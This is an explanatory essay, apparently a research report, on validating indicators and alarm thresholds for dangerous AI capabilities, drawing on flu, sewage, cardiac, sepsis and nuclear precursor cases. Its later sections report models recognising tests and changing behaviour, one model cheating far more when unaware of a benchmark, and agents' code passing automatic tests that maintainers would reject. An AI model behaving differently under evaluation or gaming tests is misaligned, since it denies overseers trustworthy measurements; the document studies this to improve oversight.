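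Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Alarming news coverage probably led healthy people to search for flu in the winter of 2012–13, but one winter's news can't be the whole explanation. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest flu treatments and possible diagnoses, which would have increased some of the searches it was counting.

### Scale and response

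A simple formula separates the ways in which an indicator can mislead:

outcome = *k* × indicator^*b*

The scale factor *k* converts the indicator's units into the outcome's. The exponent *b* describes how strongly the two move together. When *b* is 1, doubling the indicator means doubling the outcome. The table shows three outcomes that fit the same readings:

| Indicator | Outcome if *k* = 0.05 and *b* = 1 | Outcome if *k* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 | Outcome if *k* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5 |
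|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 200 | 10 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 20 | 200 | 10 |

The correlation between indicator and outcome is exactly 1 in the first two cases and 0.996 in the third, so it can't show which case is real. When the indicator rises fourfold, the outcome also rises fourfold in the first two cases, though it is ten times larger in one than in the other. In the third case, the outcome only doubles for the same rise in the indicator.

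Someone who knows *b*, and knows that *k* has stayed constant, can work out how much the outcome has grown without knowing *k*, because *k* cancels:

outcome now / outcome at baseline = (indicator now / indicator at baseline)^*b*

The total remains unknown. No number of further readings of the indicator will reveal it, because every value of *k* fits them equally well.

The scale factor *k* was not constant in Google's estimates. With *b* set to 1, dividing the official excess by Google's gives a *k* of about 1.35 in autumn 2009 and 0.37 in 2012–13. So *k* fell by a factor of 3.6 in three years, while R² within each season stayed at 0.88 or more.

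### What a trigger on relative change needs

A developer that agrees to act when the outcome has doubled needs a stable *k*, a known *b* and a sound baseline.

If *k* changes, the ratio above has to be multiplied by the new *k* divided by the old one. If the indicator doubles while *k* halves, the outcome hasn't changed and the alarm is false. If the indicator stays flat while *k* doubles, the outcome doubles and no alarm goes off.

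An alarm meant to go off when the outcome has doubled goes at 2^(1/*b*) times the indicator's baseline. That is a twofold rise if *b* is 1, a fourfold rise if *b* is 0.5, a sixteenfold rise if *b* is 0.25 and a 41% rise if *b* is 2. A developer that assumes *b* is 1 will raise a false alarm if the true value is 0.5 and act too late if it is 2.

An error in the baseline affects every later comparison. If the usual reading was 100 but the developer took its baseline in a quiet month, when the reading was 80, a later reading of 160 looks like a doubling instead of a 60% rise.

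Finding *b* takes at least two measurements of the outcome itself:

*b* = log(ratio of the two outcomes) / log(ratio of the two readings)

If the outcome doubled while the indicator went from 100 to 400, *b* is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. Checking that the formula holds requires a third measurement. The measurements can be incomplete, as long as they miss the same share each time. For example, a survey that always finds half of all infections gives the right *b*, because the undercount cancels out when one result is divided by another.

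### What a trigger on an absolute level needs

A trigger set at a level, such as 100,000 people infected, also requires *k*. The only way to get *k* is to measure the outcome directly alongside the indicator, which is called an anchor measurement. For this purpose, a survey that finds half of all infections is no longer good enough unless someone knows that it finds half.

If *b* is known exactly, a single accurate anchor gives *k*. In practice *b* is uncertain, and this uncertainty matters more the further a reading is from the anchor. Suppose *b* lies between 0.5 and 1, and the alarm is set at a reading of 1,600. If the only anchor was taken at a reading of 100, the outcome at the alarm level could be 4 to 16 times its value at the anchor. With an anchor at 800, the range is only 1.4 to 2 times. Anchors therefore need to be near the alarm level and repeated there, because *k* may have changed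 since the last one.

### How fresh anchors would have corrected Google's estimates

CDC's own figures could have served as anchors for Google's estimates, since each one was only a week or two old. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, took the level from CDC and only the latest change from Google:

this week's estimate = last week's official figure × (1 + 0.65 × relative change in Google's estimate)

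Suppose the official figure last week was 4%, and Google's estimate has since risen from 6% to 7.5%, a relative change of 25%. The corrected estimate is 4% × (1 + 0.65 × 0.25), or about 4.65%. It would be ready about a week before the official figure for the same week.

In 2012–13, this method would have put the peak 2% too low and one week late, while Google's estimate was 74% too high and three weeks late. Martin and colleagues also showed that health officials could have used the correction before that winter, because data from 2010 to 2012 alone gave a factor of 0.66.

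Most of the improvement came from the anchor, last week's official figure. Over the three seasons, simply repeating that figure would have cut the sum of squared errors from 177 to 17. Adding the change in Google's estimate reduced it to 12. The searches did contain useful information about the current week, but much less than the original correlation suggested.

For small changes, the factor of 0.65 corresponds to *b*. It ranged from 0.35 to 1.0 across ten regions of the country, and the best value for the model that Google introduced in 2013 was 1.1. Even so, using 0.65 roughly halved the new model's squared errors in 2013–14, and 1.1 did only slightly better. Weekly anchors keep each step small, so a wrong *b* adds little error. If the indicator rose tenfold with no new anchor, values of 0.65 and 1.1 would lead to estimates that differ by a factor of nearly three.

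### Measuring infections through sewage

People infected with the coronavirus shed it in their faeces, so laboratories can measure its genetic material in sewage even if nobody takes a test. CDC receives data from about 1,500 sites a week. Its older guidance, *Public Health Interpretation and Use of Wastewater Surveillance Data*, accepts trends in sewage as evidence of trends in infection, including unreported infections. But according to CDC's *About Wastewater Data*, it is challenging to estimate how many people are sick. CDC lacks a reliable *k* for that estimate, because it would need to know how much virus a person sheds over the course of an infection and how this varies with the strain and the severity of the illness.

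The value of *b* is uncertain too. Wolfe, Topol and colleagues took daily samples at eight Californian plants in the winter of 2020–21 (*High-Frequency, High-Throughput Quantification of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Settled Solids*, 2021). A tenfold rise in the virus went with about a fourfold rise in the rate of recorded cases, which makes *b* 0.58. In earlier data from different places, measured with a different laboratory method, *b* was 0.24 even after a correction for dilution, so the case rate less than doubled with a tenfold rise in the virus. Both values may be too low, because random errors in the readings flatten the fitted line and people took fewer tests at the height of the winter wave, over Christmas.

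England had an unusually good anchor in REACT-1, a national survey that repeatedly tested samples of the population, with or without symptoms. In *The utility of wastewater surveillance for monitoring SARS-CoV-2 prevalence*, Mills, Chadeau-Hyam and colleagues (2024) divided the share of people infected by the concentration of virus in sewage, which amounts to tracking *k* over time. The ratio rose as more people were vaccinated and again with the Omicron variant, probably because infected people were shedding less virus. The same concentration therefore corresponded to more infections in early 2022 than a year earlier.

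Mills and colleagues then tested whether a model using sewage data could detect if infections in each English region were rising or falling. One version updated the relationship between sewage data and infections after every survey round, and the other went three rounds, or about three months, without an update.

| Period | Right direction, with updates | Right direction, without updates |
|---|---|---|
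| February to May 2021 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| January to March 2022 (Omicron) | 81.5% | 48.1% |

Each figure comes from only 27 regional results, so the true rate behind the 81.5% could be anywhere from 62% to 94%. Still, the version without updates did no better than chance during Omicron. A change in *k* can be large enough to hide the direction of the outcome as well as its level.

Even the updated model largely missed the first Omicron peak, in January 2022, because the surveys used to anchor it all came from earlier variants. After one survey round during Omicron, it could detect 87% of local rises and falls in March. Mills and colleagues conclude that sewage data are reliable for about a month after a survey. Anchoring corrects for changes that have already happened, so a developer still needs a margin for the next change.

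### When the anchor is the problem

The measurement used to check an indicator can also become less accurate. In *Use of Wastewater Metrics to Track COVID-19 in the US*, Varkila, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2023) tested how well sewage readings identified which of 268 counties had high rates of reported cases. The area under the ROC curve was 0.95 in the first quarter of 2022 but only 0.72 in the third. Varkila and colleagues think the case counts had become less reliable, rather than the sewage readings, because Americans were testing at home and few reported the results. A researcher who treated reported cases as the truth would have rejected an indicator that was still working.

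*Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* (Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between virus levels in sewage and hospital admissions from mid-2022 to the end of 2023. But admissions peaked in September 2022, while the sewage readings peaked in December 2023. Anyone who used a fixed factor to estimate admissions from the sewage readings would have placed the hospital peak 15 months late. New variants and growing immunity may have changed the share of infections that led to hospital admission, but hospitals may also have reported fewer admissions once the international emergency had ended. The two series alone can't distinguish these explanations. A random survey like England's could have, because it doesn't depend on who seeks a test or what hospitals report.

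### Direction needs a test of its own

An indicator can track the level of something without tracking changes in it. *When Testing Went Quiet, the Sewers Kept Talking*, a five-year study in Munich, found correlations of about 0.47 to 0.79 between sewage readings and reported cases, but no significant correlation at any stage between their week-to-week growth rates. This is probably because a few large waves produce most of the correlation in levels, while random errors obscure the much smaller weekly changes.

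*Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations* compared two-week trends in sewage with trends in hospital admissions in New York State. The hit rate was 56%. When the researchers counted only changes of at least 10%, 58% of the signals were correct.

A change in an indicator also doesn't show the level of what it tracks. Varkila and colleagues also tried to identify high-case counties from the percentage change in each county's sewage readings over 15 days, and did little better than chance, because a county can have many infections and a falling trend, or very few and a steep rise. A developer should test an indicator on the same kind of claim that its trigger relies on.

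### Alert categories based on each site's own history

CDC wants to tell people whether there is a lot of virus in their area, even though it can't convert the readings into infections. Its solution is to compare each site with that site's own past. CDC's *Using the Wastewater Viral Activity Level*, updated in August 2026, sets out the method. The baseline is a typical low reading, the one that exceeds 10% of the site's readings from the past two years. CDC then calculates:

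activity level = (current reading − baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the site's readings usually vary. Because each site is compared with itself, *k* can differ between sites as long as it stays steady within each one. CDC averages the results for each week and sorts them into five categories from "very low" to "very high".

CDC sets the boundaries between categories by looking for natural gaps in two years of past readings and checking the result against clinical records. Each virus has its own boundaries, so an activity level of 10 is "moderate" for influenza A, "high" for covid and "very high" for RSV, another respiratory virus. "Very high" means far above a site's usual low, by the standards of the last two years, and doesn't correspond to any number of infections.

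This approach has two weaknesses, and an AI developer would face both if it measured its indicators against their own past. If readings stay high for two years, the baseline rises and the same amount of virus looks more normal, much as a long credit boom raises the trend used to calculate the credit-to-GDP gap. When the baseline is low, a small increase can look large. A rise from 2 to 6 is the same percentage as a rise from 200 to 600, and CDC's *National Wastewater Surveillance System (NWSS)* advises reading percentage changes together with the overall level and the site's history.

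CDC manages these problems by recalculating the baselines once or twice a year, when little virus is usually circulating, and reviewing the category boundaries every summer. After a site substantially changes its laboratory method, CDC waits for at least eight weeks of new data before including the site in state and national figures. When CDC changes its own method, it recalculates all past activity levels so that the series stays comparable. An agency or developer that revises past readings like this should also keep the originals for hindcasts.

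### Anchors for AI thresholds

A threshold such as Anthropic's doubling in the pace of progress depends on relative change. Applying it doesn't require knowing *k*, but it does require a known *b*, a stable relationship between the indicator and real progress, and a defensible choice of baseline period. Staff estimates of their own productivity and counts of the code they produce can both rise substantially while the value of *b* that links them to real progress remains unknown.

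DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is a trigger on a level, because it depends on how much harm the model's uplift would add. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer measures the length of hacking task its models can complete, and its threshold is an increase of 8 percentage points in amateurs' chance of a successful attack. It runs a trial in which some volunteers work without AI and others use a model that can complete 5-hour tasks. The model adds 2 points, so the uplift must grow fourfold to reach the threshold. If uplift is proportional to task length raised to the power *b*, one trial can't determine *b*, so the developer can't tell whether the threshold would be reached at 10 hours (*b* = 2), 20 hours (*b* = 1) or 80 hours (*b* = 0.5).

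Suppose a second trial finds an uplift of 4 points with a model that can complete 10-hour tasks. That suggests *b* is 1 and the threshold is at 20 hours. But if each trial could be off by a point either way, the uplift may have stayed at 3 points or grown from 1 to 5, and *b* could be anything from 0 to 2.3. Trials therefore have to be large to be useful as anchors. Testing models whose task lengths are further apart would give a better estimate of *b*, while testing a model close to the threshold would reduce the reliance on *b*. A developer that can afford only a few trials should probably put most of its effort near the threshold, where a mistake would matter most.

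A developer may not need to run a trial on every model. When Mills and colleagues used survey results from only 40% of local areas in each round, their model still got the direction right in 84% of held-back cases, compared with 87% when they used 90% of areas. This worked partly because the relationship between sewage and infection was similar across England at any given time. A developer could likewise run trials on some models in a family and estimate the results for the rest. It would have less reason to rely on an anchor from another company's models, or from before a major change in training that could alter *k* as Omicron did.

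An indicator with no anchors can still trigger a measurement. If a developer knows only that its indicator usually rises with the danger, it can agree to run a new trial within a month if the indicator rises 50% from its level at the last trial. A false alarm then leads to only one unneeded trial, because the developer doesn't add expensive safeguards until it has measured the danger directly. When it sets the alarm level, the developer has to add enough margin to cover the time the trial takes.

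## Why do indicators stop working?

An indicator can pass its first validation and still fail later. Google Flu Trends did so within a few years, perhaps partly because Google had changed its search engine. AI indicators can drift in the same way. They can also become less reliable because developers act on them, train models on similar tasks, and apply them to models that can often recognise a test.

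### When the reading improves and the outcome gets worse

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s widely prescribed drugs to suppress the beats. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes CAST, which tested whether suppressing them would improve survival.

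The researchers accepted only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to control, killed 43 patients taking a drug and 16 taking a placebo.

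The extra beats helped identify who was at risk, but they were a poor measure of whether treatment was working. An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it trains a model to refuse hacking tasks, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 70 to 20. The danger has hardly changed if attackers can still get nearly as much help from the model.

### How medicine tests stand-in measures

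Medical researchers call a measure that stands in for the real outcome a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed four criteria for one:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. For patients with the same surrogate reading, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth criterion is the demanding one. In symbols:

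P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Extra heartbeats fail this test. Patients with fewer extra beats had a lower risk of death, so if the drugs had affected the risk of death only by reducing extra beats, the drug group would have had fewer deaths than the placebo group. Instead, the drug group had more than twice as many deaths as the placebo group.

Prentice's fourth criterion is hard to establish, because a trial that finds no remaining difference may have been too small to detect one. Meeting the criterion with one drug is also weak evidence that it will hold for the next. Statisticians therefore also compare many trials, checking how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. A surrogate can fail this check even if it predicts very well which patients will die.

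Here is how the check might look for three AI safeguards, with invented numbers:

| Safeguard | Fall in hacking-test score | Fall in amateurs' rate of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | 50 points | 2 points |
| Removing hacking material from the training data | 30 points | 12 points |
| Monitoring users and banning attackers | 0 points | 10 points |

The test score could predict very well which model is most dangerous without safeguards, but here it is almost useless for judging which safeguard works. A developer should therefore measure the indicator on the model without its safeguards, and test the safeguards using a measure closer to the outcome.

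### An alarm that did not transfer between hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an area of only 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

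At the alarm level tested, the software missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or two thirds. It still flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, and only about 12% of those involved sepsis. Most of the correct alarms added little because doctors had already started treatment in time. Only 183 of them, covering 7% of all sepsis cases, were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic disputed the study (Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Their results differed partly because they defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis (University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The software also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise the alarm because a doctor had already noticed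 the infection. A count of reported AI-assisted attacks would have a similar flaw as an early warning, since it rises only after defenders have noticed the attacks.

Tuttle and colleagues note that outside tests of Epic's first model produced areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, so the poor result at Michigan was not simply an outlier.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital system can tune to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits. The table shows the results with each site's alarm level set to catch 60% of cases.

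| Hospital system | Area under the curve | Alarm level needed | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version is better than the old one at all four sites, but no single alarm level suits them all. If Michigan had copied Emory's level of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best area under the curve, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own validation. An AI developer that borrows another company's test has the same reason to check the alarm level on its own models.

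### Tests that models outgrow

METR's best-known indicator is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. Length means how long a human expert would take. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates success to length. In simplified form:

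ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *s* × log₂(*h*/*t*)

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. If a model solves half of the 16-hour tasks in a test, its horizon is 16 hours, regardless of how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. But if 16-hour tasks are the longest in the test and the model solves 90% of them, the estimated horizon depends on that steepness, *s*. The horizon is about 73 hours if *s* is 1 and about 200 hours if *s* is 0.6. The test can't show which is right because it has no tasks longer than 16 hours.

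METR's tasks have been too short to measure long time horizons reliably. Its *February 2026 progress report* notes that most of its original tasks took people 8 hours or less. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, but in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Those tasks therefore could not have reliably shown when a model reached a 40-hour threshold.

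The choice of tasks and statistical methods also matters more near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The new tasks in version 1.1 also changed old results, lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

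METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow has held up better than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 14 hours could then reflect a true horizon of anywhere from 6 to 32 hours.

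Models are also nearing the maximum score on other tests, including Anthropic's tests of research ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports on 37 benchmarks that models take without writing out their reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and the resulting estimate of its time horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

Measuring how well models can do AI research is getting harder, according to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models can still improve a lot on tasks like this, but people have to mark the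 results, which makes scoring slower and more subjective.

A developer should introduce a replacement test before the old one saturates, and run both on several models to learn how their scores correspond. The four hospital systems similarly kept calculating the old sepsis score in the background after switching to the new one.

### Training towards the test

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. AI developers can cause this without meaning to, because they train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain.

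Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have explicitly targeted both fields, where a computer can check a model's answers and reward correct ones. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much in work that is harder to check. Recent AI agents wrote code that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but METR found in March 2026 that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it (METR's *Notes*).

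A model that memorised a test's answers has gained only a higher score, while one trained on thousands of similar tasks has gained a real skill, though perhaps a narrower one than the score suggests. In both cases the usual result is an early or false alarm. The greater risk comes later, if the developer raises the alarm level to allow for inflated scores and then builds a model whose high score is genuine.

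Developers can measure how much familiarity with old tasks inflates a model's score by testing it on new ones, as OpenAI did when it checked Astra on recently disclosed flaws. The new tasks have to be as hard as the old ones, which a developer can check with an older model that has seen neither set. If the older model scores 40% on both sets, while the latest model scores 90% on the old tasks and 60% on the new, about 30 points of the latest model's score on the old tasks probably come from familiarity.

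### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 recorded conversations and tasks came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). The models' area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

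This is close to an upper limit on recognition, because the models had been asked directly, and it doesn't show that they act on what they recognise. Anthropic has evidence from inside its models on whether they do, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

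Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use, though one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. They improved when the description was right and got worse when it was wrong.

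peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a different result from one test that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after a line in the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and the added line hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence, so it may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen. Still, an alarm set at a 10% cheating rate would have sounded for Fable 5.2 in one version of the test and not in the other.

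Most of these results concern how models choose to behave, but alarm levels for dangerous abilities usually depend on what a model can do. Recognising a test distorts capability scores only if the model holds back or exploits the test. The effect varies too much between models for a standard correction. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, and Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of test recognition beside every safety result. An outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

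### Alarms that prevent their own confirmation

If safeguards work, they stop the outcome that the alarm predicted, and the record then shows a false alarm. Take the earlier invented example of 200 periods and ten outcomes, and suppose that safeguards prevent six of the eight outcomes that had a warning:

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 8 | 2 |
| Misses | 2 | 2 |
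| False alarms | 19 | 25 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm ratio | 70% | 93% |

The indicator is as good as before, but it looks less accurate as safeguards prevent more of the outcomes it predicts. A developer that trusted this apparent decline might drop the alarm and let those outcomes return. Counting every quiet period after an alarm as a success would be just as wrong, because then no alarm could ever count as false.

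AI developers have one advantage here, because most safeguards limit who can use an ability without removing it. Experts can therefore test the unprotected model in a secure setting, which can settle whether the alarm was right about the capability threshold even if no attack follows.

Whether the safeguards prevented harm is a separate question that requires other records. A log of blocked attempts shows whether anyone tried to cause harm. Outside experts can judge how many of those attempts would have succeeded, preferably without knowing when the alarm sounded. Attacks that used a comparable model with weaker protections give some idea of what would have happened without the safeguards. On the day of the alarm, the developer should also write down what it expects to see over the next six months if the alarm is right.

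The record should also show when people acted for other reasons. In the four-site sepsis study, Wong and colleagues compared the timing of each alarm with that of the doctors' first response, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. When the alarm was right, it typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that response, depending on the site, so it was not merely following the doctors.

An alarm can also affect the evidence used to judge its accuracy. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics as evidence of suspected infection, so a doctor who orders both because of an alert makes it more likely that the case will count as sepsis. Similarly, if a developer thoroughly tests only the models that set off the alarm, it will never discover which models the alarm missed. It should test a random sample of the other models just as thoroughly.

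The cleanest method is to run an alarm silently, as in Tuttle and colleagues' study, where doctors did not see the alerts. A developer can test a new indicator this way while keeping its existing safeguards on, but should not withhold safeguards to see whether a catastrophe follows.

### When to revalidate and when to retire

A fixed yearly check is too slow for fast-moving indicators. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it grows about 17-fold in a year, far beyond the range in which anyone had compared it with a direct measurement. Checking after every doubling, or about four times a year at this rate, is a reasonable default for an indicator that triggers expensive safeguards, with a maximum interval of perhaps six months if the indicator moves slowly.

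Some events should prompt an immediate check, including a new family of models, a major change in training, better tools, and a revised test. The check sometimes has to happen before the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught that year's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

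What the developer does next should depend on how the indicator failed:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Readings still rank models correctly, but the level has shifted | Keep the indicator and reset the alarm level with a new anchor measurement |
| The best models are near the maximum score | Replace the test and treat the alarm as on until the new one is ready |
| Scores on new tasks fall short of scores on old ones by more than the safety margin | Retire the old tasks |
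| Behaviour in tests differs from real use by enough to change the decision | Stop using the test as evidence of safety |
| A thorough test finds a dangerous model that set off no alarm | Suspend reliance on the indicator and investigate |
| Many alarms with no harm afterwards | Check the records of prevented harm before changing anything |

The developer should agree on these responses beforehand, because retiring an indicator is an easy way to avoid the safeguards it triggers. For the same reason, the developer should keep safeguards already in force until another indicator or a direct measurement shows they are unnecessary.

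Indicators can also stay in use long after better ones exist. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model. An expiry date would help. Unless someone revalidated the indicator by that date, the developer could no longer cite a low reading as a reason to leave safeguards off.

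## Can dangerous-capability tests be validated before a disaster?

No AI-enabled attack with mass casualties is on record, so nobody can calculate how often dangerous-capability tests give warning of one. The hit rate would be zero divided by zero. The false-alarm ratio is also uninformative, because every alarm so far would count as false.

Without waiting for an attack, researchers can check the steps that would lead to one. For biological weapons, most tests rest on three assumptions: a model that answers hard biology questions can help people plan, people with better plans succeed more often in the laboratory, and people who succeed in the laboratory can do real harm. Researchers can test the first two with harmless tasks. US nuclear regulators have used a similar approach for more than 40 years, with much better data.

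### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear reactor cores rarely melt, but pumps, valves and generators fail quite often. In 1978 a review group advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study such failures as "precursors", or possible first steps of an accident. The next year a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the NRC then set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

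NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant owners must report certain faults and shutdowns, and a national laboratory screens out about 85% of the reports. For events that need a detailed analysis, NRC analysts use a computer model of that particular plant, which contains the chance that each important part or human action will fail. They enter what went wrong as certain, leave everything else at its usual chance of failing, and calculate:

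score = P(core damage | what went wrong)

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two backup generators is down for maintenance, and the other starts normally. If, to use invented numbers, a generator fails to start one time in 100, and staff then fail to restore power in time one time in ten, the score is 1 in 1,000. With both generators available, it would have been 1 in 100,000, assuming the generators fail independently. Neither event damages anything, but the risk of an accident is a hundred times higher with one generator down.

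If a part is broken but nothing sets off an accident, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. They also look for faults that overlapped. A generator that fails its monthly test may have been broken since the previous test, and the risk was much higher on any day in that month when the other generator was also out of service. An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1,000,000, and as a significant precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1,000. A second analyst checks each result, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

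The NRC has also scored events from before the programme existed. In 1975 an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled many of the safety systems at Browns Ferry in Alabama. The fire scored 40%. An instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978 scored 30%. If those scores are right, there was only a 42% chance (0.6 × 0.7) of getting through both events without core damage. A relief valve that stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1977 scored 1 in 1,000. A similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island 18 months later, and the operators did not realise until the core was badly damaged.

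Nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and nine of the reported events were precursors, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Inspectors found a tenth precursor that the plant had not reported in this way. The programme identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, but two of them made up about 65% of the total risk. A count of near misses is therefore a poor measure of danger, and a count of AI incidents would have the same weakness.

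### What an AI version would lack

A precursor to an AI disaster might be a case where a user gets past a model's safeguards and obtains dangerous help, or a plot that the police stop halfway. Scoring these precursors would require a record of them and a way to estimate what would probably have happened next.

Developers hold some of the records. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes software that reviews past conversations, partly to measure how often users get past the filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that by February 2026 the company had scaled this back because it had not found the results "actionable enough to prioritize". That may have been sensible for stopping attacks, but the counts were also the closest thing Anthropic had to a record of near misses.

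Estimating what would have happened next is harder. Anthropic writes that it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, that experts disagree about how much it matters to have practical skills that are hard to learn from text, and that it must test models on safe stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Nobody has records of how often amateurs with a good plan succeed in the laboratory. Attackers, unlike the pumps and valves in a nuclear plant, also change their methods when something blocks them.

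The programme's independence also matters. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners insisted that the programme stay separate from the staff who license plants. AI developers, by contrast, run or commission many of the tests of their own models, though outside experts often grade the results.

Even without a full risk model, researchers can divide the risk of a single attempt into links:

P(harm) = P(workable plan) × P(laboratory success | plan) × P(harm | laboratory success)

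Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these chances are 20%, 5% and 10% without AI, so that one attempt in 1,000 causes harm. If a model raises the first chance to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk grows 2.5-fold. But the extra people who now have a workable plan may be less skilled than those who could have written one unaided. If only 2% of them succeed in the laboratory, the risk grows just 1.6-fold. A test of planning can't reveal this, so each link needs its own test. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three links' estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of eight.

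### Trials with written plans

OpenAI ran a 100-person study to measure how much a model helps people plan the creation of a biological threat. It hoped the work would lead to a "tripwire" for biological risk (*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, 2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Each person wrote answers to five research tasks covering different stages of the process, and experts who did not know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of ten.

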